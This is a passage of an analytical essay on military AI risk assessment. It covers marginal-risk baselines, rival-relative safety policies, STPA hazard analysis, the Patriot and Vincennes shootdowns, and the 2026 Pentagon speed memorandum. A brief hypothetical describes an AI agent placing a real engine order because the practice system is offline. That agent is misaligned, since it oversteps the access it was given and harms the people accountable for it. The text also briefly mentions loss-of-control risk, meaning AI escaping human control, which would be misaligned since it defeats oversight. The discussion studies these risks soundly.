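The conclusion about software flaws is partly out of date. It covered the open models of early 2024 and assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. By November 2026, Horne was warning that people could find and exploit old flaws at a scale once unimaginable. Defenders have also benefited from AI. A pilot project that used it to search government code found hundreds of potential problems, according to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*. The attacks are still of the same kind, as the view predicts, but their likely number changed in under three years. An estimate of marginal risk should therefore include its date and assumptions.

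A ministry can withdraw an AI tool that does badly, whereas the developer of an open model cannot recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. The ministry can also run the old process beside the new one and count the errors, provided that someone eventually learns the right answers. With intelligence, the truth may emerge months later or never. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) offers a framework for comparing an AI system with the process it would replace when the right answers are unavailable. A unit might, for example, give the same 500 intercepts to its analysts and to the tool, then examine every disagreement, though this would miss any mistake that both made.

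Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure has no way to weigh benefits against marginal risk, or to count what people lose when a developer holds a model back. A ministry has to consider benefits too, because a tool that adds some errors may also find an ambush that analysts had no time to look for. The UK directive requires part of this comparison, since projects with major risks must record why they chose AI.

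### An invented example

For errors in a ministry's own work, a short formula gives the size of the risk:

*expected harm = number of reports × error rate × share of errors missed by review × cost per missed error*

The figures in this example are invented. An intelligence unit writes 10,000 reports a year without AI. Its analysts make a serious error in 0.5% of them, which is 50 reports, and reviewers miss 10% of those errors, so 5 reach commanders. The unit then starts using a language model to draft its reports. Output rises to 30,000 a year and the error rate falls to 0.4%, which makes 120 errors. The reviewers have three times as much to read and now miss 20% of the errors, so 24 reach commanders.

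If a missed error costs £50,000 on average, the expected harm rises from £250,000 to £1.2 million a year, a marginal risk of £950,000. A test of the model alone would have shown an improvement, because the model makes fewer errors per report than the analysts did. But commanders are worse off even per report, because missed errors rise from 5 to 8 in every 10,000 reports.

To find out what caused the increase, the unit can change one factor at a time. The result depends on where it starts.

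| Order of changes | Missed errors at each stage | Due to volume | Due to error rate | Due to review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume, error rate, review | 5, 15, 12, 24 | +10 | −3 | +12 |
| Review, error rate, volume | 5, 10, 8, 24 | +16 | −2 | +5 |

Weaker review looks like the main cause in the top row, and extra volume does in the bottom row. Both calculations are correct. The factors multiply, so doubling the share of errors that reviewers miss does more damage when there are more errors. A contractor who wanted to blame the reviewers would choose the top row, and the head of review would choose the bottom one. The unit could average over all six possible orders of the factors, which gives about +13.3 for volume, −3.2 for the error rate and +8.8 for review. But that average is only a convention for dividing the blame, and no measurement could confirm it.

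Comparing what each remedy would achieve now is more useful. Restoring review to its old standard would cut missed errors from 24 to 12, while going back to 10,000 reports instead would cut them to 8. If the unit did neither and relied on a better model, the model's error rate would have to be about 0.08%, or one report in 1,200, to bring missed errors back to 5.

*Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) describes the same kind of comparison for longer processes. An analyst models the whole process without AI, then with AI in some steps, then with AI in every step where that is feasible. The analyst gives each step a range of possible outcomes with probabilities instead of a single figure. This improves on the example because a unit that expects 24 missed errors could easily see 18 or 30 in a given year, and might mistake chance variation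 for a trend.

The marginal risk also depends on what the unit would have done without AI. Suppose it needed 30,000 reports anyway and would have hired enough analysts and reviewers to keep the old standards. The baseline is then 15 missed errors, and the marginal risk is 9 instead of 19.

Distribution shift is a more serious difficulty because it can make a measured error rate useless. If the enemy switches to a dialect that wasn't in the training data and the model's error rate rises to 2%, 120 errors will get through. Analysts who don't know the dialect will also do worse, so the unit has to measure both error rates again. The formula treats every error alike, but planners still need to understand how AI fails so that they can tell when the formula's inputs are out of date.

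### Pre-AI and post-AI baselines

Now that AI has been in use for a few years, risk "without the tool" can refer to two different baselines. In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (2025), Michael Chen and Jide Alaga define a pre-AI baseline as a world without modern AI systems, such as one with only 2023 technology. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. They reviewed AI developers' safety policies and found the choice of baseline inconsistent. They worry mainly that under a post-AI baseline, each new model can look safe while the combined risk becomes unacceptable.

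The intelligence unit could have the same problem if it accepts any update that raises missed errors by no more than 10% over the version in use. Eight updates that each add 10% would all pass this test, but together they would raise missed errors from 24 to about 51 a year, ten times the figure before AI. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly warns that using existing models as the baseline could let the overall risk grow exponentially.

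A fixed pre-AI baseline would reveal the growth, but it is hard to maintain. The analysts who worked without AI retire, and their error rate can then only be guessed. The unit could keep some people writing reports without AI, but at an error rate of 0.5%, even 2,000 reports would contain only about ten errors. Working without AI may also become impractical, for instance if the enemy now sends ten times as many messages.

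The choice of baseline should therefore depend on the decision. A commander choosing between two versions of a tool needs to compare them with each other, while a minister judging whether the programme as a whole has made intelligence less reliable needs the figure from before it began. A risk register can record both comparisons, along with the total number of missed errors, which doesn't depend on any baseline.

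### Rivals as the baseline

Some AI companies also consider the risk of their models relative to competitors' models. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), examined company policies as they stood in October 2025. Of the thirteen organisations that had published a safety framework, at least six referred to this relative risk, openly or by implication: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

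Their wording varied. Anthropic's policy at the time allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection, on the grounds that Anthropic would then add little to the risk. OpenAI allowed itself a similar change but promised to announce it and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Amazon mentioned only publicly available research and existing tools, which might include other models.

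Williams and colleagues consider marginal risk sensible in general but object to this use of it. A company would have to know how capable its rival's model is and how well that model's safeguards work, which companies struggle to establish even for their own models. The total risk could also rise when a second company relaxes its safeguards, because a terrorist may not know which model has the weakest protection, or may get more help from two models than from one. Accidents, such as harmful medical advice, increase with the number of people exposed.

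Standards could then fall because one careless developer set the level for everybody, or because many small reductions added up without anyone noticing. Williams and colleagues note that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has warned of "risk creep". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of twelve developers' policies, also found that several developers measured risk against their competitors, and that this could collectively weaken standards. In April 2026, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* listed inconsistent baselines as one of the field's unsolved problems.

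Marginal comparisons can work the other way. Williams and colleagues cite GAMAB (from the French for "globally at least as good"), a principle in European transport regulation that a new system must be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art, so each safer train makes the test stricter for the next. The intelligence unit's tool would fail such a test, with 24 missed errors against 5.

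The risks from faulty enemy drones and faulty friendly drones add up, because a fault in one does nothing to stop the other from hitting friendly troops. The enemy's carelessness therefore does not reduce the need to test friendly drones. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes the same problem among companies, where each behaves recklessly partly because it expects the others to. The enemy's progress does not make the risk from friendly systems smaller, though it may be a reason to accept more risk in return for a military benefit.

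### Rare catastrophes

The formula requires rates, but the worst events have happened too rarely for anyone to estimate theirs. Eighty years without an accidental nuclear war are consistent, at 95% confidence, with any constant yearly chance up to almost 4%. If an AI warning tool raised that chance by one in 100,000, nobody could detect the change in the historical record.

People who favour marginal risk reply that comparison is most useful when absolute probabilities are uncertain. Williams and colleagues point out that relative risk can still be meaningful in such cases. For example, a ministry could show simulated false alarms to officers with and without an AI tool. If officers accepted 2% of the alarms as real without the tool and 4% with it, the tool would have roughly doubled the risk from false alarms, provided everything else stayed the same.

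However, if an AI tool doubles a risk of unknown size, the added harm is also unknown. If the yearly chance of a war that kills 100 million people rises from 1 in 100,000 to 2 in 100,000, the tool adds 1,000 expected deaths a year. If it rises from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, the tool adds 100,000. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends stating increases in absolute terms for this reason, since 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more from shark attacks. An experiment with officers can show that a tool makes matters worse, but it cannot measure the absolute increase in risk.

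Another reply is to divide a rare event into more common steps. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates what each step would look like if attackers had no language models, using historical frequencies, case studies and expert review, and then estimates what the models add. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies this approach to scenarios such as a ransomware attack on a small company. It compares a world where attackers make no significant use of AI with one where they all use it fully. Many of its figures come from past ransomware cases. For an accidental war, a ministry can count ambiguous radar tracks and test how officers respond to them, but it has to rely on judgement to estimate whether a head of government would then order a strike.

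Some critics reject the idea of marginal risk when millions of lives are at stake. *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares AI developers to a laboratory with a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, and objects to excusing such a risk because others are taking it too. Calculated correctly, marginal risk supports the objection in this case, because a second laboratory would add almost as much risk as the first. One such laboratory has about an 11% chance of causing a pandemic within a year, and a second, independent one raises the total to about 21%.

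A reply in the discussion of *marginal risk is bs* describes a harder case. Three developers each have an 80% chance of building an AI that could kill everyone, and each has only a 10% chance of making it safe. The first to succeed decides the outcome for everyone. The total risk is about 89%, and if one developer withdrew it would still be about 86%. Each developer can truthfully claim to add only about three percentage points to a risk that nobody should accept. Assessing marginal risk cannot solve this problem, because someone has to limit the total. In defence, governments would have to set that limit together, since no single ministry controls the total risk.

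### Dangers without a baseline

Some dangers have no earlier version to compare with. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* makes an exception for loss of control, in which AI systems escape the control of the people responsible for them, because that scenario does not exist without AI. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* prefers marginal risk for dangers that AI makes worse, such as cyber attacks, and contrasts them with new ones such as rogue AI. Kapoor and colleagues left AI takeover out of their analysis and acknowledged that their procedure cannot cover risks nobody has thought of. The method's developers therefore mostly confine it to AI-amplified risks.

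A defender of the view can answer that when a risk has no baseline, the baseline is zero and the marginal risk equals the total risk. The arithmetic is right, but comparing the risk with a baseline of zero adds nothing to the estimate. The ministry still has to estimate how often the event will happen and how much harm it will do, and with no past cases to count, it has to base that estimate on deliberate tests.

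The defender can also find a baseline by describing the danger more broadly. An agent that places a real order for engines because the practice system is offline looks new, but it also fits a broader description, unauthorised action by someone with valid access, which is an old problem that depots have records of. But those records describe clerks who passed a background check, fear dismissal and place one order at a time. Neither vetting nor fear of dismissal restrains the agent, and hundreds of copies of it may be running, so these records are a poor guide to what it will do.

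A planner can therefore test a proposed baseline by asking whether the safeguards behind the old rate would still work. Some would still work against a forged video of a general surrendering, because staff can telephone the general's headquarters, as they would after receiving a forged letter. The people who already deal with enemy deception can handle the video, but the ordering agent needs its own entry.

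## The view that risk belongs to the whole system

In the intelligence unit's example, extra volume and weaker review together raised the number of missed errors, and no measurement could divide the increase between them. Specialists in system safety, a branch of engineering, see serious accidents in general this way. People, procedures, data and machines interact, and the harm may depend on all of them. On this view, there is no correct figure for the share of such a risk that comes from AI. A planner who relies on one can also spend money in the wrong place, such as on a better model when the problem is a flight list that arrives late.

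### Accidents without a broken part

After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, the sociologist Charles Perrow developed a theory of why accidents are inevitable, though rare, in some systems. In *Accidents, Normal*, he attributes this to a combination of two properties. One is interactive complexity, which means that parts affect one another in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot readily understand. The other is tight coupling, which means that the process has so little slack that one failure sets off the next before anyone can step in. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a colleague can take an absent teacher's class, while a dam is tightly coupled but simple. Nuclear plants and weapon systems can have both properties.

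Four things went wrong at Three Mile Island. Three had happened before, and the fourth was the failure of a newly installed safety device. Operators could easily have dealt with any one of these problems on its own. Together, they produced readings that were correct but misleading. The operators followed their training, which made matters worse, and more than half of the core melted.

Extra safeguards do not always help, because each one adds a part that can interact with the rest of the system. Perrow reports that Scott Sagan, who studied accidents and near misses in the US nuclear defence system, argued that backups may do more harm than good. The same may be true of a second model that flags unusual inputs to a target recogniser. If the second model raises an alarm every few minutes, the crew may learn to ignore it.

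Perrow's theory leaves a planner with little to do except simplify a dangerous system, shrink it or abandon it. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), developed a method for finding the accidents it describes in advance, called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). In *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) describe a US Navy pilot who aimed at the aircraft in front, as the test plan required, and tried to fire a dummy missile. An antenna was in the dummy's way, and the software's designers had programmed it to switch to a better-placed missile in such cases, so it fired a live one. The pilot followed the plan and the software did what its designers intended, so investigators looking for a broken part would find none.

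### Looking for unsafe commands

Analysts who use STPA first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They word each hazard without naming a cause, so "the operator is distracted" does not qualify. Next they draw a diagram of who or what controls each process, with commands going down and information coming back. They then ask how each command could be unsafe, and finally why anyone or anything would give an unsafe command.

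Suppose an army protects a base with an anti-drone gun. A learned classifier labels each object in the sky as a drone, a bird or an aircraft, and a crew decides whether to fire. The base's flight desk sends the crew a list of friendly drone flights. One hazard is that the gun fires while something friendly is in its line of fire, and another is that an armed enemy drone reaches the base. Leveson and Thomas distinguish four ways a command can be unsafe, and the table applies them to the command "open fire".

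| How the command is unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | The crew holds fire while an armed drone approaches the fuel store |
| Someone gives it in the wrong situation | The crew fires at a friendly drone |
| It comes too early, too late or out of order | The crew fires before the flight desk has answered a query |
| It lasts too long or stops too soon | The gun keeps firing after the drone falls, and shells land on a village |

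In the second row, a friendly drone takes off at 10:10 with blood for a field hospital, twenty minutes early and with the flight desk's permission. The desk sends out a new flight list every half-hour, and the next is due at 10:30. The classifier correctly labels the object a drone. The crew checks its list, does not find the flight and fires, as its orders require. Nothing broke, and a test would score the classifier's label as correct. The remedy is to forbid any launch until the crew has acknowledged the flight. A planner who sorts risks by technology would probably file this accident under "AI misidentification" and pay for more training images.

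Researchers already apply the method to AI. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) treats people, teams, programs and AI agents as possible controllers. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) includes a rule that safeguards must always match or exceed the deployed model's abilities. A ministry could break that rule by installing a more capable model and leaving its safeguards unchanged.

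### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Two older cases involved highly automated weapons that did not learn from data. On the night of 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission and killed both crew members. *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013), a thesis that Leveson supervised, analyses the accident using the British and American findings.

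The Tornado was descending towards its base and did not answer the battery's electronic request to identify itself. The Patriot's computer compared the aircraft's flight path with stored criteria and classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They had been trained to trust the system and engage early, and their rules allowed them to fire in self-defence.

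The Royal Air Force's Board of Inquiry listed eight contributing factors and found no fault with the soldiers. The classification criteria covered missiles from all over the world, when they should have matched the threats in Iraq. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had no direct link to battalion headquarters and no full picture of the air traffic. One of the two sets of identification codes in use was missing from the battery's system. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably lost power, and the cockpit gave no warning of that kind of failure. McCarthy also finds faults higher up, such as an approach procedure for the airfield that took no account of where the Patriot batteries were.

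Puscas is therefore right that the Patriot battery did not technically fail, but a part of the aircraft probably did, which makes the case a less pure example than the Navy's dummy missile. But the loss of power alone would not have caused the shootdown. The computer might not have mistaken the Tornado for a missile if its criteria had been narrower, and headquarters might have corrected the mistake if the data link had been working.

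The Register (2004) reported that a Patriot battery also shot down a US Navy fighter, killing its pilot, Nathan White, as he returned to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, examined both cases. It found that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq its crews engaged nine ballistic missiles amid some 41,000 coalition flights. The roughly 60 Patriot units deployed could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If the safeguards together failed once in 500,000 observations, every million observations would produce two shootdowns.

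The board recommended giving operators more control, which would also require different training. In a briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army acknowledged that Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had weakened.

### The USS Vincennes, 1988

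On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes, while fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) found that the ship's Aegis system, a network of radars and computers, performed as designed. The system's recordings show an airliner climbing steadily inside its assigned corridor.

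The crew believed the airliner was an attacking fighter. Soon after take-off, an operator picked up a military identification code and labelled the aircraft an F-14. The code may have come from another aircraft, because the operator had aimed the query at the airport and the query zone did not follow the airliner unless someone moved it by hand. About half a minute before the decision to fire, another crew member began reporting that the aircraft was descending, although their own console would have shown it climbing. The captain's air-defence adviser passed these reports on without checking them, and the captain had less than a minute to decide whether to fire.

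Medical experts suggested that the crew member had fallen into "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect an attack reject evidence that does not fit. The equipment was also a problem, because the large screens in front of the captain could not show altitude as it changed. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff doubted that the false altitude reports had been decisive, but the general commanding US forces in the region thought the last one might have been pivotal. Both had the same recordings, so better data alone would not have resolved how much that one error mattered.

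Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that blame fell on the crew rather than the equipment. However, the remedies listed in the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* covered both, with changes to the displays and psychological testing for operators. American officers were investigating their own navy, and the chairman placed the principal responsibility on Iran, so their verdict on blame deserves some caution, and the ship's recordings are better evidence.

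### Failures that are older than learned systems

A planner could easily list several of these problems as new risks of AI. The army used Patriot in a war that its settings suited poorly, much as a learned model may face conditions unlike its training data (distribution shift). Its crews received a wrong label and had little time to overrule it, and years of automation and narrow training had weakened the skills they needed to do so. Automation bias was present too. On the Vincennes, a person whose console showed the correct altitude gave confident false reports, similar to a language model's fabrications.

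These dangers are AI-amplified at most, but the way to fix them can still depend on the technology. Patriot's engineers could read the criteria the system used to identify an anti-radiation missile and narrow them. A learned classifier has no such list to edit, so its developers would have to retrain it.

### Safety and security in one assessment

If accidents can involve several parts of a system, they can also involve both safety, which mainly concerns accidental harm, and security, which concerns enemies. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) argues that putting security threats ahead of safety hazards will make national-security failures worse, because the two interact. Commercial AI models bring new suppliers into military systems, which gives an enemy new ways to alter the data or the model. This tampering is a security problem, but it can cause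 safety failures such as inaccurate or unlawful strikes.

Separate ratings can hide such a failure. Suppose a safety team estimates how often a target recogniser makes mistakes, assuming that nobody has tampered with its training data. A security team estimates how likely tampering is, but counts the damage only as corrupted files. Both teams may rate their risk as acceptable, although neither has estimated the chance that tampering leads the recogniser to mark a hospital as a target.

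Khlaaf and West also argue that risk thresholds, the levels of risk above which someone must act, are becoming less strict. For older technologies, elected representatives, regulators and experts worked out how much risk to accept. Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of risk analysis, proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of 100 deaths a year per million people. Governments have not agreed on such a figure for AI. According to Khlaaf and West, AI companies have instead redefined safety in terms of a model's goals and general capabilities, and have cited a race with China as a reason to hurry. A system can then pass a "safety" evaluation that does not measure how often it fails at its military task.

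An established engineering scale measures how often a safety function fails when someone needs it. The strictest level allows at most one failure in 10,000 uses, and the loosest allows at most one in ten. If the drone model that fails on 5% of scenes were performing such a function, it would reach only the loosest level. Khlaaf and West warn that if the United States accepts less reliable systems for the sake of speed, it could lose the military advantage it hopes to gain.

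Their paper makes a stronger case for assessing safety and security together than for the claim that separating them lowered thresholds. They attribute the lower thresholds mainly to the new definition of safety and to arms-race reasoning, and they give no example of separate assessments causing an accident. They also recognise AI-specific failures, which they consider so different from human ones that they reject average human performance as a safety standard. A ministry could follow their advice and still identify AI-specific causes within a single joint assessment.

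### Faulty parts and missing owners

The last step of STPA is to ask why a command might be unsafe, which requires knowing how each part can go wrong. For example, the anti-drone crew might fire at a friendly helicopter because the classifier's training data contained none flying through dust. *RL-STPA* (2026), which adapts the method to systems that learn by trial and error, notes that STPA's steps apply clearly to engineered components but need to be reinterpreted for trained neural networks.

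Perrow's own evidence also limits the claim that accidents come from interactions. He thinks accidents caused by component failures are preventable and vastly more common than system accidents. He attributes even Bhopal, Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger to large, avoidable mistakes. If military accidents follow the same pattern, testing the parts would prevent many of them.

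Leveson and Thomas can answer that their method, STPA, covers broken parts as well. They report that in every comparison it found all the causes that older methods found, and more, at a lower cost. Some of those comparisons come from MIT workshops on STPA, so independent trials would be more convincing. STPA concentrates on worst cases and does not estimate how likely they are. A ministry could use it to establish that late flight lists are dangerous, but not to decide whether to fix them before spending money on protection against jamming.

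A strategy that assigns a risk to "the whole system" may leave nobody in charge of that risk. The identification equipment that performed badly in 2003 had already performed badly in many exercises, and the Defense Science Board was puzzled that nobody had made a lasting repair. Part of the reason may be that the equipment had to work between aircraft and missile batteries belonging to different services and countries.

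Leveson and Thomas warn of this "diffusion of responsibility" when several controllers share one process, and their method includes writing down what each controller must do. At the base with the anti-drone gun, the commander could be responsible for the hazard of firing on friendly aircraft. The flight desk would have to get its list to the crew before each launch, and AI testers would have to try the classifier on helicopters in dust.

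## The view that slow adoption is the greater risk

If testers spend six months trying a classifier on helicopters in dust, the base has to use its old equipment in the meantime. Some strategists think planners rarely account for the harm such delays can do. A rival may field useful AI first, and friendly soldiers may then die because they lacked a tool that was still being tested. A hazard analysis of the tool would not include those deaths. On this view, the danger of falling behind should govern the whole strategy, and armies should accept some faults in their AI and fix them along the way.

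The US government took this position on 9 January 2026, in a memorandum signed by Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War. In it, the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, told its staff to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment usually means how closely an AI system's behaviour matches what people intend.

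### The case for speed

A weapon only has to be better than the alternatives available when the fighting starts. A recognition system that misses one tank in ten still greatly helps a crew that would otherwise search by eye, and the crew needs it more if the enemy already has one. An army that starts two years after its rival can buy the same model, but it will lack the rival's two years of operator training and data collection. Delay may also make war more likely, if a rival sees that it is ahead and decides to attack. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) describes how other states' plans for "intelligentized warfare" put pressure on American forces to adopt AI faster so that they can still deter an attack. It adds that the same pressure can leave less patience for deep evaluation.

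The best evidence that AI can speed up a war comes from *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* by Kane and Chaudhry (2026), two critics of the Pentagon's approach. They report that US forces used Claude within the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform, to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of their 2026 campaign against Iran. That was more than twice the pace at the start of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. But Kane and Chaudhry write that nobody can say how many of Maven's identifications were correct.

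Both sides cite historical examples. An article in War on the Rocks, a US defence magazine, compares hesitant militaries to the navies that built steam warships with masts and sails in the mid-1800s. HMS Warrior, designed to be the most powerful ship of her day, entered service in 1861 and was obsolete a decade later. Plummer (2025), in *The Case for Caution*, responds with examples of militaries that moved too fast. In the 1950s the US Army began reorganising for nuclear battlefields. The effort took nearly a decade and left the army less ready for its actual missions. In the early 2000s it began to redesign its forces around uncrewed vehicles that never matured, then cancelled the programme after spending tens of billions of dollars.

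Plummer's examples concern whole armies, which are much harder to change back than software. They are a weak argument against trying a new model for a month, but a stronger one against Hegseth's wider aim of an "AI-first" force that redesigns its procedures and ways of fighting around AI.

### What the memorandum orders

Hegseth ordered the department to arrange with AI companies to get their latest models to the forces within 30 days of public release, and made this a primary criterion for future purchases. In June a presidential memorandum repeated the deadline. Contracts must also permit "any lawful use", which conflicts with the limits Anthropic wanted to keep on Claude.

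A new Barrier Removal Board, run by the under secretary for research and engineering, meets monthly and can waive requirements that do not come from statute. Hegseth's list of "blockers" includes testing and certification as well as hiring, contracting and data sharing. Many of the Pentagon's testing rules are its own policy, so the board can probably waive them unless Congress has also written them into law.

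### Putting the right amounts on each side

Losing to a stronger enemy is basically a non-AI security risk, because it happened to armies long before AI. It becomes AI-amplified to the extent that the enemy's strength comes from AI. Hegseth weighed this danger against AI-specific risks, such as a model that behaves in ways its users did not intend. Comparing risks from different classes is reasonable, since either kind can kill people, but the comparison should use the marginal risk of delay. If the chance of losing a war is 20% with a new tool and 21% without it, delay adds one percentage point to the risk, however terrible defeat would be.

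To compare a quick deployment with a slower one, a planner needs four estimates:

1. How likely war is during the delay, including any increase because the delay weakens deterrence.
2. How much better the force would do in that war with the new system than with the old one.
3. How likely the system is to have a serious fault that the extra tests would find.
4. How much harm the fault would do, both in war and in peacetime.

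Suppose an army can field a new target recogniser now or test it for six more months. In this invented example, if war breaks out during those months, a sound recogniser would save 200 lives compared with the old equipment, and one with a hidden fault would cause 400 more deaths. Early fielding is then the better choice if the chance of a fault is below one in three. The likelihood of war doesn't affect this choice, because the recogniser can save lives or cause deaths only if there is a war.

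The result changes for software that runs every day. Suppose a new program for predicting aircraft repairs would save 50 lives in a war if it works. If it has a fault, it will cause crashes that kill 10 aircrew within six months, with or without a war. With a 2% chance of war in that period, a working program fielded early would save one life on average, so early fielding makes sense only if the chance of a fault is below about 9%. A planner who treated war as certain would accept a chance of up to 83%.

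Hegseth told the department to approach risk trade-offs "as if we were at war". In the example, this instruction changes nothing for the recogniser, but it leads a planner to tolerate a nine times greater chance of a fault in the repair software. It therefore matters most for systems that can do harm in peacetime, including early-warning tools and the agents that order supplies.

The memorandum contains none of the four estimates. It names no rival and describes the United States as already in the lead, which if anything suggests that a few months of testing would harm it less than a country that is behind. The department may have estimates in unpublished documents, possibly including the memorandum's classified annex. Hegseth also ordered measurements of deployment speed, usage and effect on missions, and the department is to base future funding mainly on the last two. Good mission data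 could eventually provide the estimate of how much a system helps. He did not order a count of faults, although an honest measure of mission effect would include them.

The wording also makes the comparison look easier than it is. Nobody proposes to wait for perfect alignment, so the choice is between more testing and less. An army that tests less may also gain little if its rival responds by testing less too, because both would then have the new systems sooner but with more faults.

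### When the argument holds

Hegseth's conclusion is most convincing during a war in which equipment quickly goes out of date. If the enemy changes the look of its tanks every few weeks, a recognition system that spends six months in testing will be useless when it arrives. Speed also makes sense where faults do little harm and are easy to notice, as with an assistant that drafts routine letters for someone to read before sending. The argument is much weaker for an early-warning tool, because one false alarm could start a war.

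The view also holds when the step causing the delay would not have found the fault. Kane and Chaudhry separate two checks that the phrase "test and certification" can conflate. Accreditation assesses whether software would make the network it runs on less secure. A single authorisation can take 12 to 18 months, by which time the AI company may have replaced the model several times. Capability evaluation examines whether the system does its job, under what conditions, and how it fails. Kane and Chaudhry would make provisional accreditation the default for models that change often, but keep capability evaluation as an independent check that nobody can relax.

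The Army is already trying to shorten accreditation. Mitchell (2026), in *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models*, reports that the Army launched a faster process for suppliers' software in October and plans to use advanced AI models to speed up the security tests. This could save months without cutting any tests of whether a recogniser can distinguish tanks from tractors.

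### Whether the department can check what it fields

On 14 October 2026 GAO published an audit of "Responsible AI", the department's programme for making its AI safe and trustworthy. The programme was also meant to speed up adoption, on the theory that people are quicker to use tools they trust.

GAO asked ten parts of the department, including the Army, the Navy and Cyber Command, about one AI project each. Six said their offices had identified risks in operational use and four said they had not, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). The six projects are not necessarily worse, since identifying risks shows that someone had looked for them. More worryingly, three respondents did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system's outputs after deployment. A policy of fielding systems early and fixing them later depends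 on that monitoring.

Some of the obstacles were practical. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that a Marine Corps respondent could not get the programme's tools on classified networks, and that an Air Force respondent complained about suppliers who disclosed too little about their models.

Military Times reported that the office in charge had filled three of its ten authorised Responsible AI posts by February 2026. In April, 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's 2022 plan were still incomplete. The council that coordinates the work did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025.

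These figures suggest that the department was already short of people to check its AI when it decided to field more AI more quickly. They cannot show what the January memorandum changed, because GAO ran its survey between June and August 2025, months before Hegseth signed it. Ten projects out of at least 378 also may not be typical.

The department agreed by email to both of GAO's recommendations, to give the council a charter and to deal with the staffing problem. But officials had told GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while their office was being restructured. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, the department had carried out neither recommendation by 22 October. That was only eight days after the audit came out, so the officials' doubts about hiring are the stronger reason to expect little change.

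Kane and Chaudhry, who work on AI policy at the Horizon Institute for Public Service and the Future of Life Institute, call the removal of old barriers overdue. But they describe a wider shortage of testers, computers and usable data, which they argue the board cannot fix by waiving rules. In May 2025 Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's operational test office roughly in half, and the office has since stopped overseeing nearly 100 programmes. Congress authorised a testing environment, an evaluation team and a governance committee for AI, but by August 2026 the department had missed the deadlines for all three and set up none of them. It had also missed its July deadline for demonstrating the seven projects meant to prove the new approach.

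In the latest public test of Maven, from 2024, the system identified 60% of objects correctly, compared with 84% for human analysts. The current version may be far better, but without a newer public test, nobody outside the programme can estimate how much it helps or how often it fails.

Kane and Chaudhry also argue that poor testing will slow adoption, because troops avoid tools they do not trust. This has not happened with office software, at least. The number of people using the department's generative AI platform rose from 80,000 in December 2025 to 1.5 million in June 2026, according to ChatAI's *The Pentagon Turns to AI to Draft Congressional Reports*. The department announced this as a 1,775% increase, as Rogelberg (2026) describes in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off*, though under half of the workforce uses the platform. Drafting a report with AI requires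 much less trust than firing on a target it has picked, and user numbers do not show whether the tool gave good answers.

### What became of the Chief Digital and AI Office

Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026) reports that the department renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November 2026. The office is responsible for both speeding up AI and overseeing it. President Trump had ordered federal agencies in September to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official language. The new name does not refer to any technical advance, and existing programmes and regulations continue unchanged.

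It has become harder to find out who is responsible for what. Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the office's new website lists only its head, Cameron Stanley, and his principal deputy. Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who directs the Maven programme. The under secretary who runs the Barrier Removal Board has also supervised this office since August 2025, so one official is responsible for both waiving requirements and the staff who are supposed to notice when a waiver is dangerous.

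### Finding faults in use

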